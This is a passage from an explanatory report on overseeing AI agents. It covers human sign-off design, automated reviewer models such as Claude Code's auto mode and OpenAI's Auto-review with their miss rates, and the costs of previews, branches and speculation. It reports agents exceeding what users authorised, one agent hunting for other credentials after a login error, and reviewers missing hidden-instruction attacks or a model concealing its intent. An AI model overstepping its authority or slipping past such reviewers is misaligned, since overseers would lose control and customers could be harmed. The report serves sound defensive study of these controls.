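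The reviewers also need time and knowledge of the job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their professional skills in use. The person who reviews the deletions in the account closures could still close a few accounts by hand each month.

### A sign-off screen for the 1,200 accounts

The most important sign-off comes before the program pays any refunds, because refunds become final after 24 hours and the later steps use the same list of accounts. At the time of the sign-off, the export is complete and the program has saved the refunds in a file.

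| On the screen | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| The manager's instruction, word for word, and the test of dormancy: no login for two years | The reviewer can compare the list with what the company asked for without relying on memory |
| 30 accounts chosen at random, and all accounts with an open dispute or an unusually large balance, with links to their records | The reviewer can examine these properly, which nobody could do for 1,200 |
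| "Pay €84,000 to 1,200 customers", with a link to the saved file | The approval covers these amounts and recipients only, so the agent can't change them afterwards |
| "These customers will have a balance of zero, and the agent will then prepare to close their accounts" | The payment looks routine unless the reviewer knows what it leads to |
| "Logins come from the website. Nobody has checked the mobile app's records" | The reviewer can see which evidence is missing and ask for it |
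| "You can cancel a refund for 24 hours. After that, the customer would have to return the money" | The reviewer knows how careful to be and how long there is to correct a mistake |
| Buttons to approve, remove accounts, send the list back with a comment, or stop the whole task | The agent can tell an objection to one account from an objection to the task |
| The names of the reviewer and of the person who gave the instruction, and the time when the approval expires | The program can confirm that the right person signed and that the approval is still valid |

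The sample comes before the totals because people tend to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. The sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 90 app users wrongly listed as dormant. The links should also lead to recent payments and messages to customer service, which could expose the mistake.

The line about missing evidence could reveal the same mistake more directly, but the program can produce that line only if somebody has listed all the systems that record customer activity. If the app isn't on the list, the screen won't mention it, and the reviewer has to depend on the sample.

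Before the company deactivates the accounts and releases the emails, a second, shorter screen shows what has changed since the first approval. It lists the refunds that failed, the customers who have logged in and the finished text of the email. The reviewer doesn't need to examine the unchanged accounts again.

The company can test the first screen with a practice request that contains several accounts it knows to be active. If the reviewer approves it, the company should change the screen, or give the reviewer more time, before relying on the sign-off. The company should mix the practice request in with ordinary ones, because people who expect a test will probably look harder than usual.

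## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

A second AI model can take over some of the decisions that wear human reviewers out. Before an agent's tool call runs, the software shows it to this reviewing model, which lets the call proceed, blocks it or passes it to a person. The model may mistakenly let a dangerous action through, or block a harmless one and waste somebody's time.

Turan gives these errors a cost. Letting through an action that should never run costs 50 points, while asking a person about it costs 1, and so does asking about a harmless action. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being one that should never run and is otherwise harmless. Allowing it costs 50*p* on average, so the software should ask a person whenever

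50*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.02

The reviewing model must therefore put the probability that the action is harmless at 98% or higher before it lets the action run. On Turan's 125 deliberately difficult actions, a model that scored the risks could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the harmless ones to a person. Everyday work contains far more easy cases, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a reviewing model that replaces most human approvals.

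### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its version auto mode and the reviewing model the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents later changes. An action goes through up to five steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** Claude Code applies any rules that the user or the company has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt for a person, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would hide the most powerful commands from the classifier.
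2. **Routine work.** Reading files and editing most files in the project folder need no review.
3. **Fast filter.** The classifier looks at nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Second look.** If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons before it decides.
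5. **Result.** An approved action runs. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and should look for a safer way to continue.

After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. Auto mode resumes once the person approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on, whereas the original version ended the whole run. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no verdict.

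The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and most tool results because a file or web page may contain hidden instructions. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results, the classifier got worse at detecting overreach. When it gave the classifier only the tool calls, the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

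This design makes it hard for the classifier to check the facts behind an action. In the account closures, its input would include the request to delete account 4471 but not the login date that is supposed to justify the deletion.

The classifier also has to judge what the user has agreed to. Some of its rules, such as the ban on leaking data, apply whatever the user says, while others don't apply if the user has asked for exactly the action in question. Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, but "force-push this branch" does. Auto mode should also block an agent that runs into a login error and starts searching for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did in a different product.

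Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for Team customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, it announced that auto mode would be the default, a change that took effect on 14 August for new sessions unless the user had chosen another mode. In later versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

### Anthropic's error rates from March 2026

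In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. One set contained harmless actions from its own employees' work. Another contained overreaching actions from real sessions, where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
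| Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push.

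The 17% is based on only about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is more precise, but mistaken blocks add up on a long task. If the classifier reviewed all 4,800 actions in the account closures and blocked harmless ones at that rate, it would block about 19 of them, one short of the number that would bring back the approval prompts.

Anthropic's later figures look better partly because the tests were easier. In the August comparison with 1,053 human testers, the classifier missed 11% of a set of clearly dangerous commands. The March cases were harder because the user had often said something that resembled consent.

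Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial examples that were more malicious than an agent's ordinary overreach. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. None of the August figures comes from the 52 cases used in March, so they don't show how much the classifier has improved on those cases.

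### An independent test with 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that an agent could easily interpret too broadly. The requests covered four kinds of work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each kind had one request for every combination of four levels of vagueness, four levels of how much the request might cover and two levels of risk.

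A fixed rule determined what each request authorised. For instance, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's jobs for that ticket, even if a colleague had a job with a similar name.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%). Another model labelled the actions as authorised or not, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

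The 81.0% is the figure for auto mode as a whole. The classifier judged only 160 of the 253 actions. Of those, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues say their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and include only overreach that somebody noticed, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side in their test. Their miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks, since 78 of the 115 misses came from deleting stored files. Without that task, the rate would have been about 64% (37 of 58).

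The false-alarm rates were also measured on different actions. Anthropic's 0.4% is for everyday tool calls, and the 19.8% is for changes made in response to unclear requests.

The account closures resemble the ambiguous requests more closely, because the agent's most likely serious mistake is to delete the wrong account in a way that looks normal. Still, neither miss rate can predict how auto mode would handle the closures.

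### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent can approve or reject it in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees the conversation and tool results and can look things up itself, but doesn't see Codex's hidden reasoning. Access to tool results and lookups lets the reviewer check facts that Claude Code's classifier can't, but may also expose it to instructions hidden in a file.

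After three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent's turn. The user can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

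On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by hidden instructions. The rate for hidden instructions drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. OpenAI's results on artificial cases aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's results on real ones.

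One evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, tested both products against the same attacks. It ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but so few attacks worked against the Claude models without a reviewer that auto mode had almost none left to stop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

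### Letting the reviewer see an action's effects

A reviewer that reads only the command may lack the information to judge it. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the project's settings. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Caper. It runs each command in a container without network access and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the container's earlier state and tells the agent why.

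Wu and colleagues compared Caper with existing systems on 682 programming tasks that could lead to harm. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The rate was 14.8% to 18.8% with the five systems that judged commands by their text, and 6.7% with Caper. Auto mode had the best result of the five, though the researchers ran it with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic uses.

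Another test paired 102 dangerous tasks with harmless ones that used exactly the same request and command. Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. Predicted effects reduced harm about as well as observed ones, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because a prediction left it unsure.

Caper can restore only what happens inside its container, so it couldn't try out a real refund.

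### The case for a reviewing model

A model doesn't tire over a long session, and Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted, while the human testers got worse. But a model can repeat an error just as consistently. If it accepts a missing website login as proof that an account is dormant, it will probably approve deleting the accounts of all 90 customers who use only the mobile app. A tired person might approve most of those deletions too, but could recognize one of the customers and start to question the other deletions.

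A model is also fast. Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds, while a person may be in a meeting or asleep. But a company could avoid most of the waiting by having a person approve many prepared effects together, and an hour's delay before 1,200 permanent deletions would do little harm.

Speed matters more during the rest of the work, where many users switch off frequent approval prompts. For them, an automated reviewer that misses some dangerous actions may still be better than no review.

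### Shared errors, unstated intent and responsibility

The agent and the reviewer may make the same mistake, especially if they are the same model. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, which the classifier also used at its launch. Suppose two reviewers each miss 17% of overreaching actions. Both will miss about 3% (0.17²) if their errors are independent, but 17% if their errors are identical, which is no better than one reviewer alone.

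Trębacz and colleagues respond that the two models have different jobs. The agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to judge one action. This separation helps against wishful reasoning by the agent, but it helps less when both models misunderstand the user's words in the same way. A company can also choose a reviewer from another developer, as Wu and colleagues did, although they didn't measure whether this made shared errors rarer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

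A reviewing model also lacks any information the user left out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of incomplete instructions for operations work, found that agents overstepped the user's intended limits across the models it tested. A model reviewing with the same instructions has to guess those limits too, but so does a human reviewer who didn't assign the task. Auto mode at least treats anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden when one of its rules applies.

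Users can fill some of the gaps by stating limits such as "wait until I review before deploying". The agent can't lift such a limit by deciding that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for limits that must hold.

Responsibility is harder to settle when a model approves actions in place of a person. If the model approves deleting an active customer's account, nobody at the company has decided to delete it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that its reviewer will catch every dangerous action.

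Human approval alone doesn't ensure accountability, since someone who clicks through 1,200 prompts is responsible in name only. The company can make a named person responsible for the automated reviewer's rules and for regularly checking a sample of its decisions. That person needs good records. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default, but Claude Code's explanation for a block is usually just the name of a rule.

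### Who decides what in the 1,200 account closures

Fixed rules suit actions that the company already knows are irreversible. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, so the model can't change them by misreading an instruction. Where possible, the rules should cover whole tools rather than the wording of single commands. The agent could then prepare the refunds, deletions and emails but have no tool for carrying them out.

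The reviewing model can handle actions whose risk depends on the details, such as where the agent saves the export or how much customer data a database query retrieves. It can allow the clearly harmless ones, block the clearly dangerous ones and send the rest to a person. It could also flag the doubtful accounts for the human reviewer, but it would need to see the records, which Claude Code's classifier normally doesn't see.

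A person sees the prepared effects and then makes the final decision on whether to release the refunds, and later the deletions and emails. Most of the model's mistakes will then affect work that this person can still reject. The main exception is a data leak, so the fixed rules should also stop the agent from sending customer records outside the company.

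## What the structure costs in speed and capability

If each action took two seconds, an agent with unrestricted access to the live systems could close all 1,200 accounts in under three hours. With a 30-day delay before deletion, the same job takes more than a month. Nobody has to work or wait during that month, so the delay is a minor drawback. The larger ones are computing time for copies and checks, time spent waiting for reviewers, engineering work to make tools previewable and reversible, and worse results on tasks where the agent needs the live system.

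### Computing time

In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed the creation of isolated copies for coding agents. Their software made a copy for a read-only command in about 0.08 seconds and a copy with its own data in 3 to 5.5 seconds. A full snapshot took 10 to 60 seconds. One snapshot before the account closures would add a minute at most, while a snapshot before each of the 4,800 actions would add 13 to 80 hours. Cordon's checks made tasks take 22.7% longer on average. Branching databases slow down mainly when an agent keeps many branches in use.

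Checks by other models can cost much more than copies. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of having models verify a single output. Verification multiplied the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2, and the more expensive methods weren't always more accurate. The paper's method therefore checks only some steps. It starts with the last one, because no later step can correct its errors, then adds the first, and then the steps that combine the most inputs.

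### How often to stop for review

Suppose an agent stops for review every τ hours. Each stop costs *c* hours, and mistakes that the reviewer will reject arise at a rate of λ per hour. A mistake falls, on average, halfway between two stops, so the agent builds on it for τ/2 hours and then has to redo that work. The overhead per hour of work is

*c*/τ + λτ/2

More frequent stops raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/τ² + λ/2, equals zero, which gives

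τ = √(2*c*/λ)

At that interval the two terms are equal, and the overhead is √(2*c*λ).

| Cost of a stop | One rejection every | Best interval | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 hours | 49 minutes | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 20 hours | 2.6 hours | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 5 hours | 1.3 hours | 26% |
| 1 hour | 20 hours | 6.3 hours | 32% |

The exact interval between stops matters little. In the second row, stopping twice as often or half as often raises the overhead only from 13% to 16%. Shortening the wait for the reviewer helps more, since the overhead rises from 13% to 32% if the reviewer needs ten minutes but takes an hour to respond.

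The formula comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), which estimates how often a long computer job should save its state in case of a crash. At one installation, saving took 15 seconds and failures were 14.72 hours apart on average, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives the same formula from a simpler account of the lost time.

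Young assumed that the operator notices a failure at once. A reviewer finds a mistake only at the next stop, so the formula fits an agent only if it can return to the point just before the mistake. If the company has to throw away everything since the last stop, the second term doubles to λτ. With a ten-minute stop and one rejection every 20 hours, the best interval falls to 1.8 hours and the overhead rises to 18%. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) studies a more similar case, in which errors in a computation stay hidden for a while, and works out the best balance between checking for errors and saving the state.

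Reviewers also miss mistakes. If each review has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, and later reviews can catch what earlier ones missed, the agent builds on the mistake for 1.5τ hours on average. The best interval is then 1.5 hours, and the overhead is 22%. However, more frequent reviews may tire the reviewer and lower the catch rate, which the formula leaves out.

Long intervals have a similar problem, because the reviewer has more to read at each stop. If reading time grows in proportion to the work, the best interval stays the same, because each hour of work takes the same time to read however the company divides it. But the reviewer may skim instead. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, describes agents that split a redesign into eight proposed changes and then combined them into one. The engineer had to approve the combined change,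 which covered 1,325 lines in 56 files. The record can't show whether the engineer read it as closely as the eight smaller changes.

Above all, the formula holds only where the work between stops is reversible. It measures a mistake by the time needed to redo the work, which is reasonable for a list of dormant accounts but not for a refund sent to a stranger. The company should use the formula for preparatory work and require a separate stop before each irreversible step, even if the last review was recent.

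### When agents produce more than people can review

If each agent needs a ten-minute review every 2.6 hours, one person reviewing full time could in theory supervise about 15 agents. With more agents, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them, and the wait keeps growing.

A software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem. Its programmers submit work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before the changes are merged into the main version. A pull request is a staged commit for code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

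The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

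The wait for careful review got longer and had not fully recovered by 2026. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through review with written comments. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

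He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and authors did not have to fix AI-written changes unusually often. But these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and the share of reversals falls whenever the total number of pull requests grows faster than the number of reversals. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry.

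In response, some developers want to remove the human reviewer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who think humans must stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a company at one extreme of this debate, forbids human code review in its instructions to agents.

### Faster work with fewer prompts

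Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code's auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. This figure comes from a comparison of customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, not an experiment, so the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. A study by He and colleagues found that early users of AI tools had submitted far more pull requests than their coworkers even before they started using the tools. Comparing each developer with their own earlier output and allowing for company-wide changes reduced the estimated gain from 2.09 times to 1.46 times.

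The 25% figure also doesn't measure whether the extra changes were correct or useful. Even if the whole increase came from removing prompts, it would measure how much approving actions one at a time reduces output, not how much reviewing prepared effects together would reduce it.

Users' settings also suggest that the prompts are burdensome. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, and as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were driving its engineers to skip the checks entirely.

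A company that measures only the delay will underestimate the drawbacks of frequent prompts, because the users who mind the prompts most avoid the delay by giving up the protection.

### Continuing while an approval is pending

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, lets an agent do other work while a reviewer decides. The system saves the exact request and resumes it with the same details after approval. This prevents the agent from changing the request in the meantime, but it doesn't protect against drift.

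The agent can save more time by continuing with the same task as if the answer were yes. This is speculative execution, a technique borrowed from computer processors. According to *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), starting a step early saves time if the guess is good, but after a bad guess the step has to run again and the money spent on the first run is wasted.

Ro and colleagues tested this with a model as the reviewer. Later steps began while the model was still checking an earlier one. If the check changed the earlier output substantially, the software discarded the steps that depended on it. Compared with waiting for every check, the average time to a fully checked result fell by 21.9% on reasoning tasks, 30.6% on mathematics and 48.7% on programming. If *m* is the probability that the check leaves the output as it was, the expected waste is

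(1 − *m*) × cost of the steps started in the meantime

For most kinds of task, *m* was commonly above 0.6 to 0.8. For tasks that used tools, it fell to 0.10–0.13 with some checking methods, so nearly all the early work would have been wasted.

Yu and colleagues use speculation to avoid waiting for slow tools, such as a long software test. Their software works as follows:

1. While one tool call runs, a small model guesses the agent's next call.
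2. The software carries out the guess in a copy-on-write sandbox, where it can't affect the real files.
3. A second model predicts the result, so that the small model can guess the call after that.
4. When the agent makes its actual next call, the software checks that it matches the guess, that the files it read haven't changed, and that the recorded result and effects are still valid.
5. If everything matches, the agent gets the finished result. Otherwise the software discards the copy and runs the call normally.

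With speculation, agents worked 1.31 times as fast on 100 software repair tasks, 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks and 1.27 times as fast on 18 long programming sessions. The software accepted 42% of the guesses. In a separate analysis of ten recorded runs, speculation hid 47% of the original running time, while discarded work added 5% to it. Yu and colleagues estimate that the method is no longer worthwhile when the software accepts fewer than about 20% of guesses. In a sample of 4,010 checked results, they found none that the software had wrongly accepted.

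If a task spends a fraction *f* of its time waiting, removing the waiting makes it at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The long programming sessions typically spent 12% of their time on tools, which limits the speedup to 1.14 times. An agent that spends half its time waiting for people could work up to twice as fast.

Neither experiment included a human reviewer, but the formula for expected waste gives a rough estimate for one. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. If a reviewer takes an hour to consider a plan and the agent goes ahead on a branch, an average of 23 minutes of its work is wasted and 37 minutes are saved. The wasted work uses computing time but doesn't delay the task, since the agent would otherwise have been idle. But the reviewer may find it harder to reject a plan when an hour of finished work depends on it.

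Speculation also stops at irreversible effects. Yu and colleagues never let a guessed call send anything over the network, and *AOSpec* (2026), which speculates on both actions and their results, excludes effects that it can't isolate. In the account closures, the agent could prepare the deletions on a branch and write the emails while someone reviews the refunds. If the reviewer removes 60 accounts from the list, a program can also drop them from the later steps. If the reviewer rejects the test for dormancy, the agent has to redo the list, but no customer has noticed anything.

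### The engineering work

A company has to build much of this structure before the first task can use it. Yu and colleagues wrote about 11,200 lines of code for their prototype. Moving it to a different agent program would require a new adapter and compatible versions of the tools, and changing the main model would require retraining the model that makes the guesses. Smaller additions take less work. Atomix, for example, needed 17 lines of code per tool in its developers' tests.

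Sign-off also requires engineering. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved. Its design requires three main components. A ledger stores each decision with the evidence the reviewer saw. A validator checks that every route to an irreversible action passes through the required approval. An adapter holds the only credential for the action and performs it only if the approval matches the exact item, the steps taken and the policy in force.

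The credential may be the hardest part to change in an existing system. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to each company to solve this problem.

Their design can avoid some reviews by reusing earlier decisions. For code, it reuses a decision only if the project, the policy, the automated check results and the change itself all match a case that a person has already decided. They replayed 271,035 records of code review, translation and writing assistance, and the number of reviews saved varied with the kind of work. They did not compare the design with an approval system in real use. Reuse would save few reviews in the account closures, because customers' balances and histories differ.

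None of these figures includes the hours of work, but the hours per task depend on how often the company repeats the task. If reversible deletion took 40 hours to build and saved five hours of repairs each time, it would take eight rounds of closures to save as much time as it took to build. For a single round, the company would do better to use features its database already has, such as backups and a field that marks an account as inactive. Preventing a single disaster could also justify the work, but the probability of one is hard to estimate.

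### Tasks that need the live system

An agent can't always learn what it needs from a copy. Yu and colleagues met this problem with programs that run continuously, such as a web server. A copy of the files contains the agent's edits, but the shared server keeps running the old code until it restarts. Testing the server therefore had to wait for the real restart, and the software could only prepare the copy in advance. A second server in a staging environment would remove this wait but would not reproduce faults that appear only under real customer traffic.

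Other tasks depend on replies from outside, such as quotes from suppliers, and an outbox would delay those replies. An agent can't find out which email wording produces the fewest complaints without sending emails.

Measured losses of capability range from 2% with RTBAS, as reported by Wang and colleagues, to much more on some retail tasks with *POLAR*, which refuses actions outright. These tests don't measure how much capability an agent loses when it is allowed to act but has to wait for real feedback.

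A company can reduce this loss by allowing a small live trial. With an average balance of €70, ten real refunds put about €700 at risk and may show which kinds of payment fail. The agent can then use the results to prepare the remaining refunds. Similarly, the company could send a small share of customers to the changed server to find faults that appear only under real traffic, if errors there would be easy to fix.

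### Whether reversibility can speed agents up

The drawbacks described so far support the view that safety structure slows agents down. The opposing view is that the structure makes agents more useful, because they can do more without supervision when their mistakes are reversible. The two views often rest on different comparisons. Working on a branch with a final review is slower than having unrestricted access to the live system, but it may be faster than asking for approval 4,800 times.

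There is some evidence that this structure doesn't always make agents slower or less capable. The file system YoloFS more than halved interruptions per task without reducing success, although the interruption count excludes the final review. Wu and colleagues' Caper system can undo a blocked command, so it prompts the agent to look for a safer alternative and the task can continue.

Yu and colleagues made the most direct speed comparison by building their own version of PASTE, an earlier method that runs ahead only with calls that have no side effects. Their version made the long programming sessions 1.16 times as fast, while TomasuLLM made them 1.27 times as fast. TomasuLLM can also run ahead with some calls that change files, because it changes copies that it can discard. Part of the difference comes from TomasuLLM's other features, such as guessing several steps ahead.

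An experiment could decide between the two views by assigning similar tasks at random to three arrangements: free access to the live system, approval of every action, and work on a branch with reviews at set intervals. Some tasks should need live feedback. The researchers would count correctly completed tasks per day and per hour of human attention, including time spent on repairs over the following months. They would also have to record irreparable harm, since an arrangement could look fast only because its mistakes harm customers without adding to repair time.

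If reversibility raises usable autonomy, agents working on a branch should complete more tasks than agents that need approval for every action, without causing more harm. If they also perform as well as agents with free access after accounting for repairs, the structure does not reduce performance on those tasks. If they still perform worse, the difference is the performance lost to the protection, and a company can compare it with the harm avoided. Evaluations should report results for tasks that need live feedback separately, because an average could hide a large loss on those tasks.

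## How much of a long task becomes checkable

How much harm a company avoids depends on how many of the agent's violations somebody stops in time. Three things have to go right. The action has to pass through software that can hold it back, the preview has to show the fact that makes the action wrong, and the reviewer has to notice that fact and refuse. If these happen independently with probabilities *m*, *f* and *r*, the share of violations stopped is

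*m* × *f* × *r*

If any one of the three fails, the violation gets through. At PocketOS, *m* was zero for the deletion because the agent sent its request straight to the cloud provider. In the account closures, *f* is zero for the 90 customers who use only the mobile app, as long as the preview takes its dates from the website's login records. *r* falls when the reviewer gets tired.

Outboxes, branches and previews determine *m* and *f*. The product *m* × *f* is the share of violations a reviewer could stop, so it is a rough measure of checkability.

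### An illustration with 40 irreversible steps

Suppose a task has 40 irreversible steps, the agent violates its instructions on 1% of such steps, *m* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.9. All four numbers are assumptions. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *m* × *f* × *r*))⁴⁰

| Source of *r* | *r* | Violations stopped | Chance that at least one gets through |
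|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| Human testers, clearly dangerous commands | 0.136 | 12% | 30% |
| Claude Code's classifier, ambiguous requests | 0.297 | 25% | 26% |
| Claude Code's classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 0.89 | 76% | 9% |
| A perfect reviewer | 1 | 86% | 6% |

The values 0.136 and 0.89 come from Anthropic's controlled study, and 0.297 comes from the independent test by Ji and colleagues. If the reviewer catches as little as Anthropic's testers did, the rest of the structure makes almost no difference, since the chance would still be 29% even if *m* and *f* were both 1. Better previews help more when *r* is 0.89, where raising *f* from 0.9 to 1 cuts the chance from 9% to 6%.

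These values of *r* may not apply to another company's reviews. Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake, whereas a finance employee would have to answer for a mistaken payment. The classifier's rate fell from 0.89 to 0.297 when the violations became less obvious. The measured rates may also include part of *f*. If a tester approved a command because its wording didn't reveal what it would do, multiplying by 0.9 counts the same failure twice.

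Mistakes are rarely independent. A violation that is hard to show in a preview is probably also hard to notice, and one wrong rule can affect many steps. Dependence between steps doesn't change the expected number of violations that get through, which is 0.40 per task without a check, 0.35 when *r* is 0.136 and 0.10 when *r* is 0.89. But if the violations cluster, fewer tasks go wrong, and the ones that do have more violations each. For example, one faulty test for dormant customers can select 90 active ones at once.

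A company can estimate its own values by planting violations in a staging environment and counting how many the software holds, how many the preview reveals and how many the reviewer refuses. It needs to plant many, because even if the reviewer refuses all of 20 planted violations, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). The test also covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

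### Small changes that add up

A reviewer can approve every step correctly and still end up with a bad result. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports an experiment in which 19 models edited documents through long simulated workflows in 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation. By the end, even the leading models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, and they compounded without warning.

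If a reviewer compares each version only with the one before, an error missed in the third round won't show up as a change in the fourth, because both versions contain it. A branch keeps the original, so the reviewer can compare the final version with that instead.

That comparison doesn't help when the changes are spread over many tasks. Suppose the company closes dormant accounts every quarter, and each time the agent proposes shortening the required period of inactivity by a month to save storage. Each reviewer sees a change from 24 months to 23, or from 23 to 22, and finds it reasonable. After three years the company is closing accounts after one year of inactivity, which nobody would have approved at the start. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a security system adjusts its alert thresholds. Each adjustment is defensible,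 but together they cause the system to miss more and more.

The company can limit this by comparing each proposal with a fixed baseline and requiring approval from someone more senior once the total change exceeds a set amount. But harm can still build up in quantities the company didn't choose to track.

### Late effects, influence and inaction

Some effects appear only after it is too late to undo them. If the company restored its database from an old backup six months after the closures, the deleted accounts would come back. The preview of the deletions was accurate, but nobody had said what should happen after a restore. Keeping the data for 30 days wouldn't help, because the problem takes six months to appear. The company could schedule a later check, but it would only detect the harm after it had happened.

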